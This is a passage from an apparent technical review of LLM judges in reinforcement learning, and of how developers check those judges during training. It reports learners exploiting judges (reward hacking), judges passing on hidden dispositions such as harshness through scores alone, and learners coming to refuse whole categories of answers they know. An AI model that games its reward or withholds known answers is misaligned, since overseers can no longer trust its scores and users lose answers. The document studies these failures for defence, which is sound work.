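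Absorption determines the direction of the first push. In the first training step, transfer is approximately

η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the sampled lists c. The term d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and k(c) measures how far reinforcing that list also raises the preference margin. If the sloth judge gives a list an advantage of +0.6 and the lemur judge gives it +0.4, then d is +0.1. With a positive k, this pushes the learner towards sloths. With a negative k, the same scores push it towards lemurs.

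To test whether the difference between the judges caused the transfer, the researchers split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which they differed. Removing the second part, which made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, eliminated the transfer in both cells they tried, although the learner's policy moved about as far as before. Replacing the scores with their ranks within each group did not noticeably reduce transfer, so rounding off fine differences may not be enough to block it.

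### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges that preferred being polite, gentle or neutral. The learners still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the test questions were about their own manner of answering. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of learners.

At step 80, six cells showed established transfer, but only four had moved in the judge's direction. In the other two, the learner changed direction during training and ended up less rude or less persuasive than its partner. A seventh cell, with a rude judge, showed transfer earlier in the run, but it had faded by step 80. The three cells where the judge's scores aligned least with the learner's preference, as measured before training, showed no transfer.

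The clearest case was a harsh judge that scored words Qwen had invented. The average transfer was 0.95 times the standard deviation between pairs, so the learner moved fairly consistently towards harshness, though not necessarily by much. Its choices between descriptions of itself, inferred from their probabilities, shifted by at most 0.7 percentage points in this case. The largest such shift towards any judge's disposition was 1 percentage point. These results show that undesirable dispositions can pass through scores alone, but the researchers did not test whether the learners were ruder or harsher in ordinary conversation.

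### Whether a judge from another family helps

Hidden preferences transferred more weakly when the judge and learner were different models. When Qwen judged the Llama learner and Llama judged the Qwen learner, Kim and Choi found no established transfer in any of the 46 cells. Average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002, with a 95 per cent interval around the lower value that included zero. The judges' scores still reflected their preferences, but on different lists, so reinforcing those lists did not reliably move the learner's preference.

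Belonging to the same model family is only a rough guide to this compatibility. Transfer was not established for judges with 8 billion parameters either, even when they came from the learner's own family, although the researchers tested them in only eight cells. Some transfer between families is also possible when a learner imitates text. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen and Llama learners trained on number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen learner then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the Llama learner's rate rose from zero to only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between models to parts of a trait's internal representation that are specific to each model.

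Llama lost the capitals of former states even when the judge came from another model family. After training at the 35% cut with a judge from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma or OLMo family, it refused to give 89 to 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known. The learner can recognise a former state from the question, whichever model rejected the answers. A hidden preference, by contrast, depends on patterns in letters or numbers that happen to affect a particular learner. A judge from another family can therefore reduce the risk of passing on a hidden preference but still pass on the same blind spot.

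Both studies used narrow tasks and short runs. Kim and Choi's learners had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and their judges returned precise log-probabilities, which may carry more hidden information than a yes-or-no verdict. Longer training does not necessarily strengthen the effect. When Kim and Choi extended one cell to 160 steps, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

Yue and Vance used larger learners, but only for short factual answers, with small adapters and a fairly strong KL penalty. Blind spots also spread in smaller learners, though more weakly. Yue and Vance wanted to repeat the test with open-ended requests that a learner could refuse, but the judges' wrong rejections there did not concentrate on particular categories, so they trained no learner on that task. It remains unknown whether blind spots spread in the same way when a judge marks long answers.

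## Checking the supervisor while training runs

Twelve false rejections caused one learner to lose a whole category of answers while its average scores hardly changed, so developers need a way to check the supervisor during the run. They can mark a small sample of the learner's answers using a trusted reference and compare those marks with the supervisor's verdicts. The reference may be an answer key, a set of tests, an expert or a stronger judge. Its marks should not affect the learner's reward, or the learner may start to exploit the reference too.

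### Two error rates

The judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose that, according to the reference, 50 sampled answers are right and 50 are wrong. If the judge accepts 15 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones, its false acceptance rate is 30 per cent and its false rejection rate is 10 per cent.

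Developers need both rates, because two judges with similar overall agreement can make opposite mistakes. Wang and Qi (2026) rescored an agent's attempts at airline customer-service tasks with several automatic checks in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. A language-model judge accepted 10 per cent of the failed attempts and rejected 21 per cent of the successful ones. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list accepted 21 per cent of the failed attempts and rejected 12 per cent of the successful ones. Both agreed with the reference about equally well overall. With only 20 tasks, the difference in their errors may be chance. At these rates, a learner rewarded by the program would be reinforced for more failed attempts than one rewarded by the judge, but would miss rewards for fewer successful ones.

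With both rates, developers can also correct the judge's figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the rates from answers that both people and the judge have marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the usual correction, in which the learner's true accuracy is

(share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

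If the judge in the example accepts 60 per cent of a new batch, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50 per cent. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

### Why the rates go out of date

A judge's error rates depend on which learner it is marking, so developers cannot measure them once and reuse them for another learner. When Fiedler had Mistral Large mark biology answers from two models, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Applying one set of error rates to both models can reverse their ranking, and in the biology test it placed the less accurate model first with high confidence.

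Wrong answers from a stronger model are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote and 83 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. The stronger model contradicted itself less often, and its early mistakes led to consistent but wrong solutions. Judges also reject more correct answers on harder problems. They often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they may reject a right answer when their own is wrong. As a learner improves or moves on to harder problems, its judge's error rates will therefore change, even if the learner never exploits the judge.

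Exploitation changes them much faster. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 learners on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that could not see the correct answers. At the start, each judge's threshold was strict enough to reject a fifth of the right answers.

| Judge | Learner's parameters | False acceptance before training | False acceptance in steps 101–150 |
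|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5 billion | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 billion | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 45% | 99% |

Out-of-date rates also make the correction wrong. Suppose the judge in the earlier example still accepts 60 per cent of answers, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 30 to 50 per cent. The learner's true accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 25 per cent, whereas the old rates would still give 50 per cent.

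### How often to check

Across the 12 pairings that Wang tested, the share of wrong answers the judge rejected typically fell by 30 per cent between steps 13 and 49. A first check at step 100 would have come after most of the damage. These runs had no KL penalty and the judges did not reason before answering, so exploitation was probably faster than usual. In the rubric experiments, exploitation sometimes began only after several hundred steps. A sensible schedule would be to check about every ten steps at first, then less often until the end of training.

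Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the learner's own answers at the start and end of training. That makes studies comparable, but it gives developers no chance to stop a run that is going wrong.

Correcting the reward takes far more reference verdicts than monitoring it. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a trusted checker replaced a faulty one on some training steps. Using the trusted one on every tenth step was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the learner kept producing the text that triggered the false acceptances.

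### What a sample can rule out

Suppose the reference checks 100 verdicts and finds no errors. If the judge's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the check therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. The former-state blind spot needed wrong verdicts on only 1.6 per cent of the training questions, so a check of this size could miss it.

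The margin of error is wider for the false acceptance rate, because only wrong answers count towards it. If the learner is right 90 per cent of the time, a random sample of 100 answers includes about 10 wrong ones. A judge that rejects all 10 could still have a false acceptance rate of 26 per cent. As the learner improves, developers have to seek out its wrong answers or mark larger samples.

Several answers to the same question also tell developers less than the same number of answers to different questions. All four false acceptances by the judge in Wang and Qi's airline test came from one task that the agent had attempted four times. Counting attempts put the upper limit on the judge's false acceptance rate at about 20 per cent, while counting tasks put it at about 37 per cent. To show that the rate is at most 5 per cent, developers would need the judge to make no false acceptances on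 about 59 separate tasks that the agent failed.

A random sample can miss a whole category. The former states made up 17 of 750 training questions, so the chance that 100 random questions include none of them is about (733/750)^100, or 10 per cent. It is 8.5 per cent if no question can appear twice. The average sample would contain only two or three, too few to establish a pattern.

Developers should draw a set number of answers from each category. If a judge rejects half of the correct answers in a category, a sample of five correct answers will include at least one rejection 97 per cent of the time. Drawing ten answers from each of 20 categories would require 200 reference verdicts.

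The categories must also be narrow. Of the 750 questions, 142 asked for a capital, so a breakdown by type of question would have mixed the 17 former states with 125 other places. Yue and Vance recommend a check before training that needs few or no labels. The judge scores the answers that the untrained learner gives consistently, and developers count the rejections by category. They can expect the learner to give up a category that the judge mostly rejects. This check can mislead where the learner is consistently wrong.

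### A judge that gave every dataset the same score

Wang and Qi found a different kind of fault in a judge on their platform, which improves agents using records of their work. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform had the judge score the training set's diversity from 0 to 1, and rejected sets that scored too low. The judge was instructed to reward sets built from many tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few, and its prompt included the degree of imbalance as a number.

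The researchers tested 172 settings ten times each. The settings covered three judge models, four prompt wordings, four levels of imbalance, sets built from 3 to 12 tasks, and two agents. Some settings also varied how the judge had to return its score.

The deployed judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs with the production prompt and sets built from three tasks, whether the largest task supplied 33 or 83 per cent of the examples. It returned the same score when the researchers removed all mention of imbalance from the prompt. There was no sign of a fault, and the platform's operators had assumed the judge worked because it always returned a score. But on sets built from six tasks, the judge's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew.

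The score was flat at all four levels of imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations, always with the smallest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. That judge was used in 33 of the 37, so this count alone doesn't show that size matters. Better evidence comes from a comparison on identical datasets, where the small judge's score stayed flat while the scores from both larger judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, tracked the imbalance.

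Restating the criterion as a limit the judge could check also worked. The new wording capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The small judge followed this rule in all 30 runs, while under the original wording it never scored comparable sets that low. A short program could apply the same rule with less compute, leaving the judge to assess qualities that are harder to count.

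### Checks for particular failures

Comparing the judge's verdicts with a reference shows how often the judge is wrong, but not why, or what the learner has picked up from it. More specific checks can help:

| Suspected failure | Check | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner exploits the judge | An unrelated judge regrades a sample | One more expensive verdict per sampled answer | Errors that both judges share |
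| The learner depends on hints | Test with correct hints, shuffled hints and no hints | Two more passes through the test set | A general loss of ability, without a comparison learner |
| The learner withholds answers it knows | Block the refusal and mark the forced answer | One more answer and mark per refusal | Refusals in unexpected words |
| The judge ignores a criterion | Delete the relevant information and compare the scores | About 40 calls to the judge | Criteria that nobody tests |
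| The supervisor contributes nothing | Train with a trivial supervisor instead | At least one more training run | Small effects, unless developers repeat the runs |

**Regrading.** Yang and colleagues used a reference judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. At that price, regrading one answer in 200 would add about 10 per cent to the cost of judging. The reference judge can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe learners that were trained with reasoning judges and gave answers that also fooled the reference judge. Adding more judges may help little, since Gupta and Joshi also report that a panel of nine frontier judges gave only about as much independent information as two.

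**Removing hints.** *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method, which gives hints only after a failure, with a baseline that uses full hints. The baseline did slightly better when tested with correct hints, but without hints it scored 33.6 and the new method scored 38.4. The baseline also did worse with shuffled hints, so it had come to rely on hints even when they were useless. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar check into training. It estimates whether success with a hint is likely to carry over to the question alone, and rewards the hint writer for hints that make this more likely.

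**Forcing answers.** Making a learner answer every question helps show whether it has lost knowledge or has only become unwilling to answer. In Yue and Vance's experiments, learners trained with the strict Qwen judge lost only 1.8 points of accuracy when forced to answer. If forced answers remain good, a new run with a more lenient threshold may be enough. If they are poor, as in the runs where Qwen refused everything, developers should also look for damage to the answers.

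**Deleting the signal.** Wang and Qi advise repeating this test whenever the judge model, prompt or request format changes. They also recommend checking that technical settings take effect. Their company's gateway had been dropping the required output format from requests without reporting an error.

**Using a trivial supervisor.** A trivial critic might give generic comments or comments written for other answers. Rating the critiques is no substitute for this check. In Kim and colleagues' creative-writing study, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the learner's revisions improved little more with them than with critiques from smaller critics.

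A random reward can serve as the trivial version of a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without that control, a developer might have credited the whole gain to the judge. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so the result of a control run on one learner may not apply to another.

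When training fails, a control run with perfect rewards can help show whether the supervisor is at fault. None of the judges that Wang tested clearly improved the learners' accuracy. With an answer key as the reward, the larger learner gained 5.4 points, so the judges were probably at fault in its case. The smaller learner showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its failure to improve with the judges is not evidence against them.

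### When no trusted reference exists

A long essay or a research plan may have no answer key and no judge that developers have reason to trust. Developers can have experts label a fixed set of answers once, then have the judge rescore the set whenever the judge or its prompt changes. This detects changes in the judge, but not new ways the learner exploits the judge, because the learner's latest answers are not in the set. Experts also need to label some recent answers.

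Choosing those answers carefully can matter more than labelling many. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, learners trained on their own majority votes, and the researchers obtained correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. For an essay judge, reasonable targets would be the highest-scoring answers and those on which two judges disagree.

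Developers can also look for signs of exploitation without deciding which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model was better at detecting cheating by coding agents when it compared ten attempts than when it saw one; its macro-F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63. It still missed most cheats that depended on the meaning of the code.

Wang and Qi would let an automatic system approve a change only if the judge's reliability has been measured and a copy of the old version has been saved. Otherwise, a person decides. In their tests on prompt edits, restoring the saved prompt brought back the agent's original behaviour, while new prompts written to undo an edit did not. They did not test changes to weights, but the same precaution would mean keeping the last checkpoint that passed every check. Restoring a saved version cannot undo what the agent did in the meantime. While the edited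 prompts were in use, they changed the outcome of 17 per cent of tasks beyond normal variation.
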